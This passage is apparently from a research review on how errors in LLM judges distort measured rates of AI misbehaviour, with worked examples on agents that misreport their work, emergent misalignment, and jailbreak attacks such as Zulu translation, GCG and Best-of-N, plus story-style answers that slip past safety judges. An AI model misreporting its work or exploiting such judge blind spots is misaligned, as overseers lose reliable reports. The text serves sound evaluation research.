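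Young reports a third rate, 74.4%, for the text patterns without the panel. This matches the paper's results by model, but averaging its results by hint type, weighted by number of traces, gives about 81.9%. The panel therefore contributed either 8 points or less than one, depending on which figure is right. The discrepancy does not affect the comparison between the full pipeline and the Sonnet judge, because both breakdowns give the same totals for those two.

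### What the judge can see

Changing the text the judge reads can also change the property being measured, even if the rubric stays the same. In *Lie to Me*, a keyword search found that models acknowledged the hint in about 87.5% of cases in their thinking text, but in only about 28.6% in their answer text. The first figure measures what a developer with access to the thinking text could find, and the second measures what an ordinary user would see.

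Sometimes judging is nearly impossible without the missing material. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) describes a system that retrieved three passages to answer a question about the average cost of adding a second floor to a house, then replied that the passages did not contain enough information. A judge given only this reply found nothing wrong with it in three runs. When also given the passages, it identified a price range per square foot in one of them.

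Kumar and colleagues measured the effect of showing judges the source document. They had three judges, whose prices differed by a factor of 10 or more, check claims from LLM-AggreFact, a collection of datasets in which people have labelled whether a source document supports each claim. Without the source, the judges' balanced accuracy was between 0.565 and 0.587, where 0.5 is chance. With the source, it was between 0.775 and 0.795, so the worst judge with the source beat the best one without it. Although the task was nominally the same, a judge that could not see the source could only assess whether a claim looked plausible.

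Access to the source also determines whether the laboratory can correct a rate. Youden's J is twice the balanced accuracy minus 1, so for these judges it rises from 0.13–0.17 without the source to 0.55–0.59 with it. After a Rogan–Gladen correction, a one-point error in the observed rate would become an error of about 6 to 8 points without the source and less than 2 with it.

Giving the judge extra material does not always help. On news summaries, a judge given a correct reference summary instead of the article had a balanced accuracy of 0.552, compared with 0.565 for a judge given neither. Giving the judge both removed 82% of the gain in precision that the article alone had brought. This is probably because an article has many acceptable summaries, and a judge may treat a difference from the reference as an error. On questions with a single right answer, a reference helped. A plausible but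 wrong source document was worse than none, raising false alarms per error-free answer from 12.4 to 20.9.

The judge does not need the whole source either. Using only the most relevant 11% preserved 98% of the recall, which suggests that a judge of long agent transcripts could work from well-chosen excerpts. The judge in the overclaiming study similarly worked from lists of opened and unopened files instead of the full transcript. However, whoever selects the excerpts may leave out the evidence of a failure.

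Kumar and colleagues at the company Hosho derived predictions from a theory of control systems and wrote them down before running the experiments. Only 32 of the 81 predictions they tested met the criterion they had set, so support for their theory is weak. The comparison with and without the source does not depend on that theory, and it uses labels from people outside the study.

### Where to put the threshold

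Many judges return a score, and a threshold turns it into a verdict. The effect of moving the threshold depends on what the score measures. Suppose judge 1's score measures its *confidence* that an agent misreported its work. With a higher threshold, the judge misses more cases and raises fewer false alarms. Its error rates might then match judge 2's, which would lower the reported rate from 12% to 7%, but the true rate would still be 8.75%. If the score instead measures how *serious* the misreporting is, a higher threshold excludes minor cases, and the true rate falls too.

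Scores for emergent misalignment are of the second kind. Saxena (2026) follows the usual procedure in *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*. GPT-4o scores 400 answers to eight open-ended questions, with thresholds of 30 for alignment and 50 for coherence. Saxena trained models on harmful medical advice that came with a trigger phrase. Between 12.2% and 22.8% of the answers were misaligned when the prompt included the phrase, and at most 1.0% were when it didn't. A contrast this large would probably remain with a different threshold, but smaller differences might not. A fixed threshold also does not make judges equally strict, as the almost 20-fold gap between GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B showed.

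The coherence threshold can also change the denominator. If 100 of 400 answers are incoherent and 60 of the coherent ones are misaligned, the misalignment rate is 15% of all answers but 20% of the coherent ones. This matters because training often makes models less coherent. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight models on 13 datasets that can cause emergent misalignment. The share of coherent responses from one model, Qwen3-8B, fell by 26.5 percentage points on average. The remaining coherent responses may not be typical of the model.

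#### What the generic prompt counts

Researchers disagree about what the usual alignment prompt measures. Under the definition Domingues and colleagues adopt, misalignment is emergent only if it appears on questions and in content outside the training domain and reflects a change in behaviour rather than lost ability. Several kinds of low-scoring answers do not meet this definition. A model trained on bad medical advice may give more of it, one trained on fiction may answer a serious question with a story, and one that has lost knowledge may give dangerous advice by mistake. A judge that sees only the question and the answer cannot reliably tell these cases apart, because neither shows what the model was trained on.

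This hardly matters for showing that emergent misalignment exists, since a few unmistakable answers to unrelated questions are enough. It matters much more for measuring how often misalignment occurs and for comparing models. A rate of 10% can mean that a model is broadly misaligned, or that it answers one of the questions badly nearly every time.

Domingues and colleagues therefore replaced the single rate with eight behaviours, such as deception, sycophancy and discrimination, each with its own rubric. They removed test questions that overlapped with the training domain and measured lost ability separately. The average change across the eight behaviours correlates well with the single rate (0.84 across 104 fine-tuned models), but the single rate misses some changes. Models trained on insecure code had a rate of 0.00 on the eight standard questions, yet they had become more discriminatory.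 The two measurements also use different questions, so the difference in results can't be attributed to the rubric alone.

A rubric also has to specify how refusals are counted. Refusing a dangerous request is good behavior, so the response stays in the denominator as aligned. Domingues and colleagues exclude refusals to answer factual questions, because they contain nothing to check for hallucination. When their Llama judge scored responses from 0 to 9 instead of 0 to 100, only 3.1% of its misalignment verdicts changed, but its agreement with human labels about which responses were refusals fell from a kappa of 0.75 to 0.56. If the judge misses a refusal to answer a factual question, that response can be wrongly included in the denominator of the hallucination rate.

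#### A grid of thresholds

To test how much the usual thresholds matter, Domingues and colleagues recalculated their results for 15 combinations, with coherence thresholds of 30, 50 and 70 and alignment thresholds from 10 to 50. The ranking of the eight models barely changed. Its correlation with the original ranking never fell below 0.976, which corresponds to two adjacent models swapping places, and all the swaps were among four models with similar scores. The models' average scores were also stable, with a standard deviation across the 15 combinations of 3% to 12% of the mean, except for one model whose score was almost zero.

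These scores are not misalignment rates. If a model's rate is $r$ before fine-tuning and $r'$ afterwards, the score is

$$\Delta = \frac{r' - r}{1 - r}$$

which is the increase as a share of the largest possible increase. It can stay the same while both rates move. Suppose that with an alignment threshold of 30, fine-tuning raises a model's rate from 10% to 40%, and that with a threshold of 50 it raises the rate from 20% to 47%. The score is 0.33 in the first case and 0.34 in the second, but the original model looks twice as misaligned under the higher threshold. Domingues and colleagues do not report how the rates themselves vary across the grid. Their result supports comparisons of how much fine-tuning changed each model, averaged over many datasets and behaviours. It does not show that a single published rate, such as 20% on eight questions, would be similar with another threshold. Anyone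 who has the judge's original scores can check this in seconds, without a single new call to the judge.

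## Judge errors that differ between the systems compared

Researchers usually measure a rate to compare it with another, such as a new model's with an old model's or one attack's with another's. When the same judge configuration scores both systems, its errors cancel only partly, even if it is equally accurate on both. If it makes more mistakes on one system's outputs, the comparison can show a difference that does not exist or reverse a real one.

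### The algebra of a comparison

Suppose the laboratory compares two agents, A and B. If the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity on both, the observed gap is the true gap multiplied by Youden's J, which is 0.80 for judge 1. The gap shrinks but keeps its sign, provided J is positive.

When the error rates differ, the gap contains extra terms. Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, derives them for teams that want to release product changes on the strength of judged tests. Write $p$ and $\theta$ for the observed and true rates as before, $J_A$ for the judge's J on agent A, and $\Delta q_1$ and $\Delta q_0$ for the amounts by which sensitivity and specificity are higher on B than on A. Then

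$$p_B - p_A = J_A(\theta_B - \theta_A) + \Delta q_1\,\theta_B - \Delta q_0\,(1-\theta_B)$$

Suppose both agents misreport in 8.75% of their transcripts, and judge 1's specificity is 0.95 on agent A but 0.90 on agent B. The judge then reports rates of 12.0% for A and 16.6% for B. With 1,000 transcripts from each agent, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 1.5 to 7.6 points, so a significance test would find a difference between two agents that misreport equally often. Collecting more transcripts would only narrow the interval around the wrong value. B's true rate would have to fall to about 2.7% for its observed rate to match A's.

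As with single rates, specificity matters most for rare behaviours and sensitivity for common ones. In Schultzberg's example, a change to a product raises the share of good answers by 2 points, to 65%. The judge's sensitivity is 3 points lower on the new answers, so the measured share falls by 0.25 points.

### Distorted comparisons in practice

Fiedler found that judges reversed the ranking of two models in real data. Two open models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered biology questions from MMLU-Pro. Two judges read each model's reasoning, with the final answer removed, and decided whether it led to the correct option. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen, but one judge put it 12.7 points behind and the other put it 11.5 points behind.

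The error rates in Fiedler's paper suggest that the judges' sensitivity differed more between systems than their specificity did, although the text stresses their low specificity on Gemma. The judge Mistral Large accepted 98.8% of Qwen's correct reasoning but only 74.6% of Gemma's, while its specificity differed by 5 points. The difference in sensitivity alone would put Gemma about 18 points too low.

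Fiedler then applied the Rogan–Gladen correction with labels from Qwen's outputs only, and Mistral Large's gap grew to −33 points. When two systems share one set of error rates, the correction divides the observed gap by J, so it enlarges a gap with the wrong sign and cannot reverse the sign.

An attack can also produce outputs that a particular judge tends to score wrongly. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested eight attacks on three small open models. One attack translates the request into a language such as Zulu and translates the response back. It had the highest success rate (96.0%) under a keyword rule that counts any response without a refusal phrase as a success, and the lowest (2.7%) under a Qwen3 judge with a written rubric. The researchers read 50 of the final responses and found that 31 only translated the request back into English,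 so they contained no refusal phrase but gave no help.

A good overall accuracy figure can hide differences in judge error between systems. Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, examined an automatic scorer that checks whether models make claims about invented films, cities and scientists. Its F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity, was 0.916 on 288 responses, but its false-alarm rate ranged from 2.6% to 33.3% across six ways of prompting the models. These rates are rough because there were only 48 responses per prompt, and a joint test could not rule out that the true rates are equal.

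Crayton's check on 300 matched cases is more convincing. According to the scorer, a follow-up message expressing confidence in the model's knowledge raised the rate of unsupported claims by 9.3 points compared with a neutral one. A reference rater that labelled the same responses found an increase of only 2.3 points, which could be chance. The reference rater was another LLM, so the check shows that the two results differ but not which is right.

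### Human labels for 6,642 apparent jailbreaks

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested judges against human labels. The researchers sent 100 harmful requests from HarmBench to four open models (Gemma 3 1B, Gemma 3 27B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 32B), using five attack types (direct prompting, GCG, GCG-REINFORCE, Best-of-N and PAIR). The StrongREJECT judge screened the responses, and people labelled 6,642 of those it flagged as harmful.

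The human labellers considered 1,437 of these responses harmful and 5,205 harmless, so StrongREJECT's precision on this sample was about 22%. The paper gives the shares as 78% harmful and 22% harmless, apparently swapping the two. A strict human standard does not explain the low precision, because the labellers counted partial compliance as harmful even if the information was wrong. The figure pools unequal numbers of responses from each attack and model, so it is not the precision for any one of them. Nobody labelled the responses that StrongREJECT passed, so the data do not show which harmful responses it missed.

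The researchers then tested four other judges on 2,746 of the labelled responses, with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses for each pairing of attack and model. Besides accuracy, the table includes the AUROC, which is the chance that a judge scores a random harmful response above a random harmless one. An AUROC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

| What varied | Result |
|---|---|
| Attack | JailJudge's AUROC on Llama 3.1 8B was 0.48 for GCG-REINFORCE and 0.64 for GCG |
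| Model, with the same attack | The HarmBench classifier's accuracy on direct prompting was 45% for Llama 3.1 8B and 58% for Gemma 27B |
| Model size | Accuracy was slightly lower on the smaller models' outputs |
| Request | Average accuracy was 70% on the 41 easiest requests and 53% or 57% on all 100 (the paper gives both) |

Each pairing has about 137 responses on average, so a single accuracy figure is uncertain by about 8 points either way. The 13-point difference between Llama and Gemma is one of the more striking results among 80 combinations of judge, attack and model, so some of it may be chance. The study shows convincingly that judges do badly on these responses, but it is weaker evidence about which systems they do worst on.

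#### What the "coin flip" refers to

The paper concludes that judges in adversarial safety tests are on average only slightly better than a coin flip. This result depends on how the researchers built the sample. When half the responses are harmful, a judge that labels everything harmful is right 50% of the time. The StrongREJECT filter had also removed most plain refusals, which are easy to label correctly.

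Suppose an attack produces 10,000 responses, and StrongREJECT flags 1,000 of them, including all 216 that are truly harmful. A second judge that flags the same 1,000 would be 50% accurate on a balanced sample of flagged responses and 92% accurate on all 10,000, but it wouldn't help find the 216 harmful responses among the 1,000. "Coin flip" therefore fairly describes how well these judges separate real successes from false alarms among flagged responses, but not their accuracy on everything a model writes. Balancing the sample was still sensible, because a judge that labels everything harmless would be 78% accurate on the full, unbalanced set of labels.

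#### Success rates after correction

The researchers also multiplied each attack's success rate by the judge's precision. In their main example, Best-of-N had the highest raw success rate but the lowest corrected one, so the judge's false alarms reversed the ranking. As in Gao's comparison of jailbreak judges, this correction removes false alarms but does not add back successful attacks that the judge missed.

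It may also underrate Best-of-N, which makes up to 10,000 attempts per request. If 22% of flagged responses are real successes and the judge's errors are independent, a request with one flagged response has a 22% chance of containing a real success, but a request with five has a 70% chance. The paper recommends collecting several flagged responses per request before counting the request as a success. Errors on the same request are probably correlated, so the chance with five flags is somewhat below 70%.

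### Response style

Models differ in how they write, and style alone can change a judge's error rates. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, took 100 responses to harmful requests, half of them unsafe, and had an LLM rewrite each as a bulleted list, a news report and a story. Fresh human labels agreed with the original ones in 99% to 100% of cases, so the rewriting had hardly changed the responses' content.

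Bulleted lists made little difference, but stories raised the false negative rate (the share of unsafe responses that a judge misses) for three of the four judges.

| Judge | False negative rate, original | False negative rate, story |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 0.12 | 0.36 |
| ShieldGemma | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| WildGuard | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.04 | 0.02 |

The HarmBench classifier's false alarms also fell, so it flagged 55 of the original responses and only 39 of the stories. A model that tends to answer in narrative form would look much safer under this judge than an equally harmful model that writes plainly. The test included only 50 unsafe responses. The largest increase, 0.24, is 12 responses, which is too many to be chance, but WildGuard's increase is only five.

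### Same-family favouritism

A judge may also favour outputs from its own model family, meaning models from the same developer. This bias is hard to measure because the family's answers may really be better. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, collected 9,312 judgments in which four families of open models judged each other's answers in pairs, with no judge rating its own output. A comparison of each judge's support for its own family with its support for the others suggested that Qwen had a bias of 16 points and Yi almost none, but these figures closely followed the quality of the families' answers.

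They then kept the answers fixed and compared the judges. Qwen's answers won 62.0% of comparisons under the Qwen judge and 54.4% under the other judges, a difference of 7.6 points. All four families showed favouritism on this measure, from 3.4 points for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma. Adding human quality labels to the analysis did not reduce the favouritism. The median gap between adjacent models in the top ten of AlpacaEval, a chatbot leaderboard, was 1.1 points, so favouritism of this size could easily reorder closely ranked models.

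Hiding the models' names is worthwhile but may not help much, because judges can apparently respond to the style of the text as well as to names. Judges find text from their own family more predictable, and when Awuni and colleagues accounted for this, the same-family effect shrank by 61%. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, showing or hiding the names changed the judges' preference for their own answers by only about 8%. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found the opposite pattern in an experiment that removed stylistic cues. Self-preference was no longer significant after controls for quality and strictness, but explicit authorship labels brought bias back.

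In *Identity-cued scoring asymmetry in LLM verification of realist CMO extraction*, Søfteland, Kvernebo and Bhatti-Søfteland (2026) asked whether LLM judges favour their own model family by more than their scores vary when they repeat a judgement. Five LLMs from different families extracted explanations of how interventions work from a published research review, and a judge from each family scored every extraction from 0 to 3. Four of the judges at first appeared to favour their own family, but the judges differed in strictness by up to 0.43 points. After adjustment for this, the remaining favouritism was smaller than the variation between repeated scorings for three families, and the results for the other two were inconclusive.

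Favouritism this small is unlikely to matter for a single score, but it can still distort a comparison of averages. If repeated scores vary by 0.2 points and the favouritism is 0.05, averaging over 400 items reduces the noise to 0.01 but leaves the favouritism at 0.05. Checking that favouritism is smaller than the repeat noise in a single score is therefore too lenient a test for rates based on hundreds of outputs.

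### Selecting the best of many samples

Many attacks generate several responses to each request and count the request as a success if the judge flags any of them. If the judge flags a share $f$ of harmless responses, independently of each other, the chance of at least one false alarm in $K$ harmless responses is

$$1-(1-f)^K$$

| False-alarm rate per response | 1 response | 10 responses | 100 responses |
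|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 1% | 1.0% | 9.6% | 63.4% |
| 5% | 5.0% | 40.1% | 99.4% |

With judge 1's false-alarm rate of 5%, a safe model would seem to fail on nearly every request after 100 attempts. An attack that makes 100 attempts would therefore appear much more successful than one that makes a single attempt, even if the judge is equally accurate on every response. In practice, the apparent failure rate rises more slowly with the number of attempts because false alarms tend to cluster on particular requests. If the same 5% of requests always triggered them, further attempts would not raise the rate at all.

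Real successes also accumulate with repeated sampling. Nguyen and colleagues had Llama 2 7B answer 50 harmful requests 100 times each, without any jailbreak. The share of requests with at least one apparent success was 100% under the keyword rule, 80% under a trained classifier and 50% under the Qwen3 judge. In an informal manual check, it was about 42%. With a single response per request, the rate was zero under all three judges. Repeated sampling also produced false alarms, and their number depended on the judge.

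Successes that appear only after many attempts deserve the most suspicion. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), a paper on training models to solve mathematics problems, proves that the expected share of false positives among successes rises with the number of attempts needed. If a checker wrongly accepts 1% of incorrect solutions, a model that cannot solve the problem will still have, on average, one solution accepted in every 100 attempts.

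*Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) found that judge errors affected its results less than these calculations might suggest. Human labellers checked 400 responses that StrongREJECT had flagged. The judge's precision was 59% for single responses and 54% in the riskiest cases, where it had flagged only one of many samples. Most successful runs contained several flagged responses, so at least one was probably a true positive. Correcting for the errors lowered the success rate of the GCG attack on Llama 3.1 8B from 65% to 62% with 50 samples, and from 32% to 25% with one.

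The single-sample correction does not match the stated precision, since 59% of 32% is 19%, whereas the corrected rates imply a precision of about 79%. Repeated sampling finds more real successes at either precision. But StrongREJECT's precision was only 22% in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, so a precision measured on one set of attacks and models cannot safely be used to correct the rates from another.

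### Remedies and what they cost in labels

Even without labels, researchers can choose a judge from a model family that is not in the comparison and give every attack the same number of attempts. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many conclusions about which system is safer rest on success rates that are not comparable. Matching the number of attempts removes one reason the rates may not be comparable.

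The most direct remedy for unequal errors is to label outputs from each system. The next table shows the effect this would have for agents A and B, whose true rates are equal, with 1,000 transcripts from each. The Rogan–Gladen rows use 100 positive and 200 negative labels per calibration set, and the last two rows use 300 random labels per agent.

| Method | Total labels | Expected gap, B minus A (points) | 95% interval |
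|---|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | 0 | 4.6 | ±3.1 |
| Rogan–Gladen, agent A's labels for both | 300 | 5.7 | ±3.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate labels | 600 | 0 | ±7.4 |
| Human labels alone | 600 | 0 | ±4.5 |
| PPI++, separate labels | 600 | 0 | ±3.8 |

Using agent A's labels for both agents saves money but makes the false difference between them larger. Collecting separate labels for each agent removes the false difference, although even the best method could miss a real difference of 3 points. Smaller calibration sets are of little use for comparisons. When Crayton corrected each prompt's rate with 48 labels, an observed difference of 11.3 points became 3.2 points, with an interval from −14.6 to +19.7.

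Sharing labels between systems when a test finds no difference in the judge's error rates rarely saves work, because the test itself needs many labels. Crayton estimates that detecting a 10-point difference in false-alarm rates takes about 292 truly negative responses per condition. To have an 80% chance of detecting the laboratory's difference between 5% and 10%, the standard formula gives about 435 per agent. A non-significant result from a smaller test is only weak evidence that the error rates are similar. On Fiedler's mathematics questions, Mistral Large's J did not differ significantly between the two models, yet shared calibration gave a gap of −8.9 points when the true gap was +0.3.

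*Stratified correction*, such as correcting short and long responses separately, needs fewer labels than calibrating the judge for each system when there are many systems. Suppose judge 1's specificity is 0.96 on short reports and 0.84 on long ones, whichever agent wrote them. If a twelfth of agent A's accurate reports are long and half of agent B's are, the judge's specificity is 0.95 for agent A and 0.90 for agent B. With 300 labels per length group, the correction takes 600 labels for any number of agents, whereas calibrating separately for five agents with 300 labels each would take 1,500. If the agents also differ in another way that affects the judge, some bias remains, so it is sensible to check the correction against a few fresh labels from each new agent.

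A *style-matched control* tests whether style is causing the judge's errors to differ between systems. An LLM rewrites both systems' outputs in one style, as in the experiment by Eiras and colleagues, and the judge scores them again. If the gap between the systems' scores changes but the human labels do not, the judge was reacting to style. The rewritten outputs need new human labels because rewriting can change the property being judged. For example, a rewritten agent report might lose the only sentence in which the agent admitted skipping some files. Eiras and colleagues needed 100 new labels for each style.

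## What recounts, re-extraction and human audits can establish

Every correction so far relies on stored verdicts, sums and human labels that may contain mistakes. An *audit* checks for these mistakes by repeating part of the pipeline and comparing the results. It can find errors only in the part it repeats, so readers need to know which part that was to interpret a clean audit.

### Four kinds of audit

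A *recount* adds up the stored verdicts again. It can reveal a wrong denominator, a lost row or a mismatch between two tables, such as the one in Young's faithfulness results.

*Independent re-extraction* means deriving the answers or labels again from the raw text, with separately written code or a different model. It would have exposed the parser that read every INCORRECT as CORRECT, whereas a recount would have confirmed that parser's score of 100%.

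*Re-judging* the same outputs with a different judge can show that some verdicts are wrong, but not which ones. In *blind human relabelling*, people label a sample of outputs without seeing the verdicts. This is the most expensive of the four and the only one that compares the judge with the reference standard.

| Audit | Errors it can find | Errors it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Recount | wrong sums, wrong denominators, lost rows | misread answers, wrong verdicts |
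| Independent re-extraction | parsing errors | wrong verdicts, parsing assumptions that both extractors share |
| Re-judging | wrong verdicts on which the judges differ | errors that both judges make |
| Blind human relabelling | wrong verdicts in the sample, including those that judges share | errors outside the sample, the labellers' own mistakes |

None of these four audits can detect outputs that were never saved. If crashed runs left no transcript, a rate that excludes them will still pass all four. The simplest check is to compare the number of planned runs with the number of saved transcripts.

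An audit also cannot reveal that a definition is wrong if it uses the same definition. CyberGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, describes a known software flaw to an AI agent and asks for an input that triggers it. The agent passes if its input crashes the vulnerable version of the program but not the repaired one. Ding and Wu (2026), in *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation*, ran the model GLM-5.3 on all 1,507 tasks, and it passed 1,286 (85.3%). An LLM then traced the cause of each crash that did not closely match the reference crash. It attributed 89 of the passes to a different flaw that the repaired version also happened to fix, and there was too little evidence to classify another 10. Excluding these 99 passes lowers the pass rate to 78.8%. Recounting the passes, or even rerunning every input, would still have given 85.3%, because the pass rule does not depend on which flaw caused the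 crash.

### What blinding removes

People who see a verdict before they label an output tend to agree with it, which psychologists call *anchoring*. People who know which experimental condition an output came from may also label it in line with the result they expect. A *blind recount* prevents both by having a person or model label the outputs again, without seeing the first verdicts or the condition, and then totalling the new labels.

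Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, used this design in a study of emergent misalignment. They put the same harmful advice into a model's prompt either as examples of how an assistant had answered or as documents to consult. Claude Opus 4.8 then judged the model's answers to unrelated questions. For the audit, the researchers drew 80 of the 640 answers in each of four groups. Two annotators saw only the question and the answer, and a third settled their six disagreements.

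| Group | Misaligned, human labels | Misaligned, judge |
|---|---|---|
| Financial advice as examples | 31.3% | 27.5% |
| Financial advice as documents | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Sports advice as examples | 26.3% | 26.3% |
| Sports advice as documents | 1.3% | 0.0% |

The judge had seven misses and three false alarms in 320 answers, giving a sensitivity of 85.1% and a specificity of 98.9%. The differences between examples and documents are 31.3 and 25.0 points using the human labels, and 27.5 and 26.3 using the judge's. This is strong evidence for the study's main result, because the annotators did not know the conditions and so could not have favoured one. All four groups are the same size and contributed equally to the sample, so the rates need no reweighting.

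Even with blinding, the text itself can reveal the condition, for example if one condition produces longer answers. A blinded labeller may also still want a particular result, and this can bias the labels if the labeller can guess which ones would produce it. This matters most when researchers label their own data.

An unblinded check can be much less informative than it looks. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (Ye, Tawfik and colleagues, 2025) audited MedCalc-Bench, a benchmark in which models compute medical scores from patient notes. GPT-4 had extracted the patient data behind the reference answers, and an LLM auditor flagged many of these answers as wrong. A physician picked seven flagged cases, read the auditor's criticism of each, and agreed with every criticism. Three physicians later recomputed 50 disputed scores, in most cases without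 seeing the earlier answers, and found the original answer acceptable for 10 of them.

The two results are compatible. If 80% of flagged answers are wrong, all seven in a sample of seven will be wrong about one time in five. The first check was too small to reliably detect that a fifth of the flags were mistaken, and the physician had read an argument against each answer before deciding.

### What true independence requires

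A blinded auditor can still repeat the original mistake. Re-extraction is independent only if the new code relies on different assumptions. Two programmers who both take the last capital letter in a response as the answer will misread the same responses. A second judge should come from a different developer, and it should work from the raw output because the first pipeline may have removed relevant evidence.

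Even these precautions only make it less likely that the errors coincide. To find out whether they do, researchers need reference labels. Suppose two judges give yes-or-no verdicts, with error rates $e_1$ and $e_2$, and disagree on a share $d$ of the outputs. Each disagreement contains exactly one error, so the share on which both are wrong is

$$b = \frac{e_1 + e_2 - d}{2}$$

Without reference labels, $d$ shows only that the average error rate is at least $d/2$. It sets no upper limit, because two judges that always agree may both be wrong.

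### How much a clean sample proves

Suppose the laboratory's auditors read 60 of a judge's positive verdicts, chosen at random, and find no mistakes. If a share $e$ of all the positives were wrong, the chance of such a clean sample would be $(1-e)^{60}$. Setting this to 5% gives a 95% upper limit:

$$e = 1 - 0.05^{1/60} \approx \frac{3}{60} = 5\%$$

This shortcut is the *rule of three*: if $n$ checked items contain no errors, the error rate is probably below $3/n$.

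A sample of the judge's positives can't be used to measure how many cases the judge missed, because it contains only cases the judge flagged. A judge that flagged only the ten most blatant of the 87 real cases of misreporting would pass this audit despite missing the other 77. Gao's Qwen2.5-7B judge came close to this, with high precision but a sensitivity of only 17%.

To find misses, the auditors have to read negatives. Judge 1's 880 negatives contain about 13 misses. A random sample of 100 will contain about 1.5 on average, but has about a 21% chance of containing none. The auditors would need to read about 180 negatives to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

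If human auditors read 100 of the 880 negatives and find no misses, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 3% on the miss rate, at 95% confidence. Up to 26 of the 880 could therefore be misses. With judge 1's 74 true positives, 26 misses would mean a sensitivity of only 74%. By comparison, a 5% error rate among the 120 positives would affect six transcripts. For a rare behaviour, a given error rate among the negatives therefore affects the overall rate far more than the same error rate among the positives.

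### Reweighting samples of hard cases

Auditors often concentrate on outputs where two judges disagree. This finds more errors per label, but the sample then needs the same weighting by group size as calibration labels chosen by verdict:

$$\hat\theta = \sum_h \frac{N_h}{N}\cdot\frac{x_h}{n_h}$$

Here group $h$ contains $N_h$ of the $N$ outputs. People labelled $n_h$ of the outputs in that group and found $x_h$ positives. The next table shows how this could work for the laboratory's two judges. The auditors read all 70 disagreements and random samples of the rest.

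| Verdicts | Transcripts | Labelled | Found positive | Estimated positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both judges positive | 60 | 30 | 28 | 56 |
| Judges disagree | 70 | 70 | 23 | 23 |
| Both judges negative | 870 | 100 | 1 | 8.7 |
| Total | 1,000 | 200 | 52 | 87.7 |

The raw share of positives in the audit is 26%, but the reweighted estimate is 8.8%, close to the true rate. If the auditors had read only the cases where the judges disagreed, they would have missed the roughly nine positives that both judges overlooked and the four cases that both wrongly flagged.

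Most of the uncertainty comes from the last group. Each label there represents 8.7 transcripts, so finding two positives instead of one would raise the estimated rate by almost a percentage point. If auditors use nearly all their labels on disagreements, they leave the largest group almost unchecked.

#### CyberGym's blind review

Ding and Wu also used this kind of reweighting to check their assessment of whether each CyberGym task is consistent, meaning that its description, patch and program versions all fit the same flaw. The model deepseek-flash assessed every task twice with the same prompt. The two rounds agreed on 1,400 tasks, and experts decided the other 107. Reviewers who saw neither round's labels then checked 90 of the 1,400, sampling those labelled inconsistent at a higher rate.

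| Label from both rounds | Tasks | Reviewed | Labels changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No inconsistency found | 1,134 | 40 | 0 |
| Repaired version still has a flaw that fits the description | 149 | 25 | 2 |
| Description and patch both concern another flaw | 98 | 18 | 0 |
| Misleading description | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| Wrong patch | 9 | 3 | 0 |

The reviewers kept 88 of the 90 labels. The raw error rate is 2.2%, but both errors are in a group that the review oversampled. Weighted by group size, the estimate is $(149/1400) \times (2/25) = 0.85\%$, or about 12 wrong labels. If the same two errors had been among the 40 reviewed tasks with no inconsistency, the estimate would have been 57 wrong labels.

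The evidence is weakest on problems missed in both rounds. Finding no errors in 40 tasks gives an upper limit of 7.5%, or 85 of the 1,134. Since the audit labelled 338 tasks inconsistent in total, the true number could be noticeably higher. Ding and Wu therefore do not treat 0.85% as an upper limit.

In one of the two errors, the model looked only at the selected patch, although the repaired version already contained a later fix. In the other, it counted a flaw in a function that the description did not cover. Both errors came from the same subtype of inconsistency, in which a second copy of the faulty code remains unrepaired. Another 44 tasks have that label, so they would be the best ones to check next.

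The review supports the task-consistency labels, but not the drop in the pass rate from 85.3% to 78.8%. That drop depends on separate verdicts about the cause of each crash, and no one has checked a sample of those verdicts by hand.

#### A sample that cannot give a rate

Liu and colleagues ran a second audit on 80 answers from their other experiments, deliberately including difficult cases. A single blinded rater confirmed all 14 of the judge's positives and found 20 more that the judge had missed. The judge had therefore caught 14 of the 34 positives, a sensitivity of 41%, but the researchers warn that the sample is not representative.

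The sample of 80 answers is still informative. Only ten were chosen because the judge had narrowly rejected them or filtered them out. Even if all ten were misses, the other 70 contained ten more. Apart from seven positives that the researchers included on purpose, the judge caught only seven cases among those 70. Its sensitivity in these experiments was therefore probably well below the 85% of the first audit, and the rates it produced for them are probably too low.

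### When two audits give the same rate

The MedCalc-Bench audit produced two estimates of how many reference answers were wrong. In one phase, Gemini 2.5 Pro was given the original answer and GPT-4's derivation of it, and flagged 279 of 1,047 answers (26.6%). In the other, it was given only the patient note and the question, and computed the score itself. This put the number of answers that were wrong or impossible to compute at 286 (27.3%). Ye and colleagues call the agreement between the two estimates a sanity check but not direct validation.

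The match is weaker evidence than it appears, because similar totals can come from different lists of errors. If the two phases had flagged answers independently, they would have shared only about 76. Gemini also did both phases, so if it misapplies a scoring rule in one, it will probably do so in the other. Running each question five times and taking a supermajority vote removes random mistakes but not consistent ones like this, as Ye and colleagues acknowledge.

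The choice of denominator also contributes to the match. In the second phase, the runs did not agree on an answer for 160 questions, and the 27.3% error rate counts all of these as correct. Among the 887 questions with an agreed answer, the error rate is 32.2%. If all 160 unresolved answers were wrong, the rate for the full set would be 42.6%.

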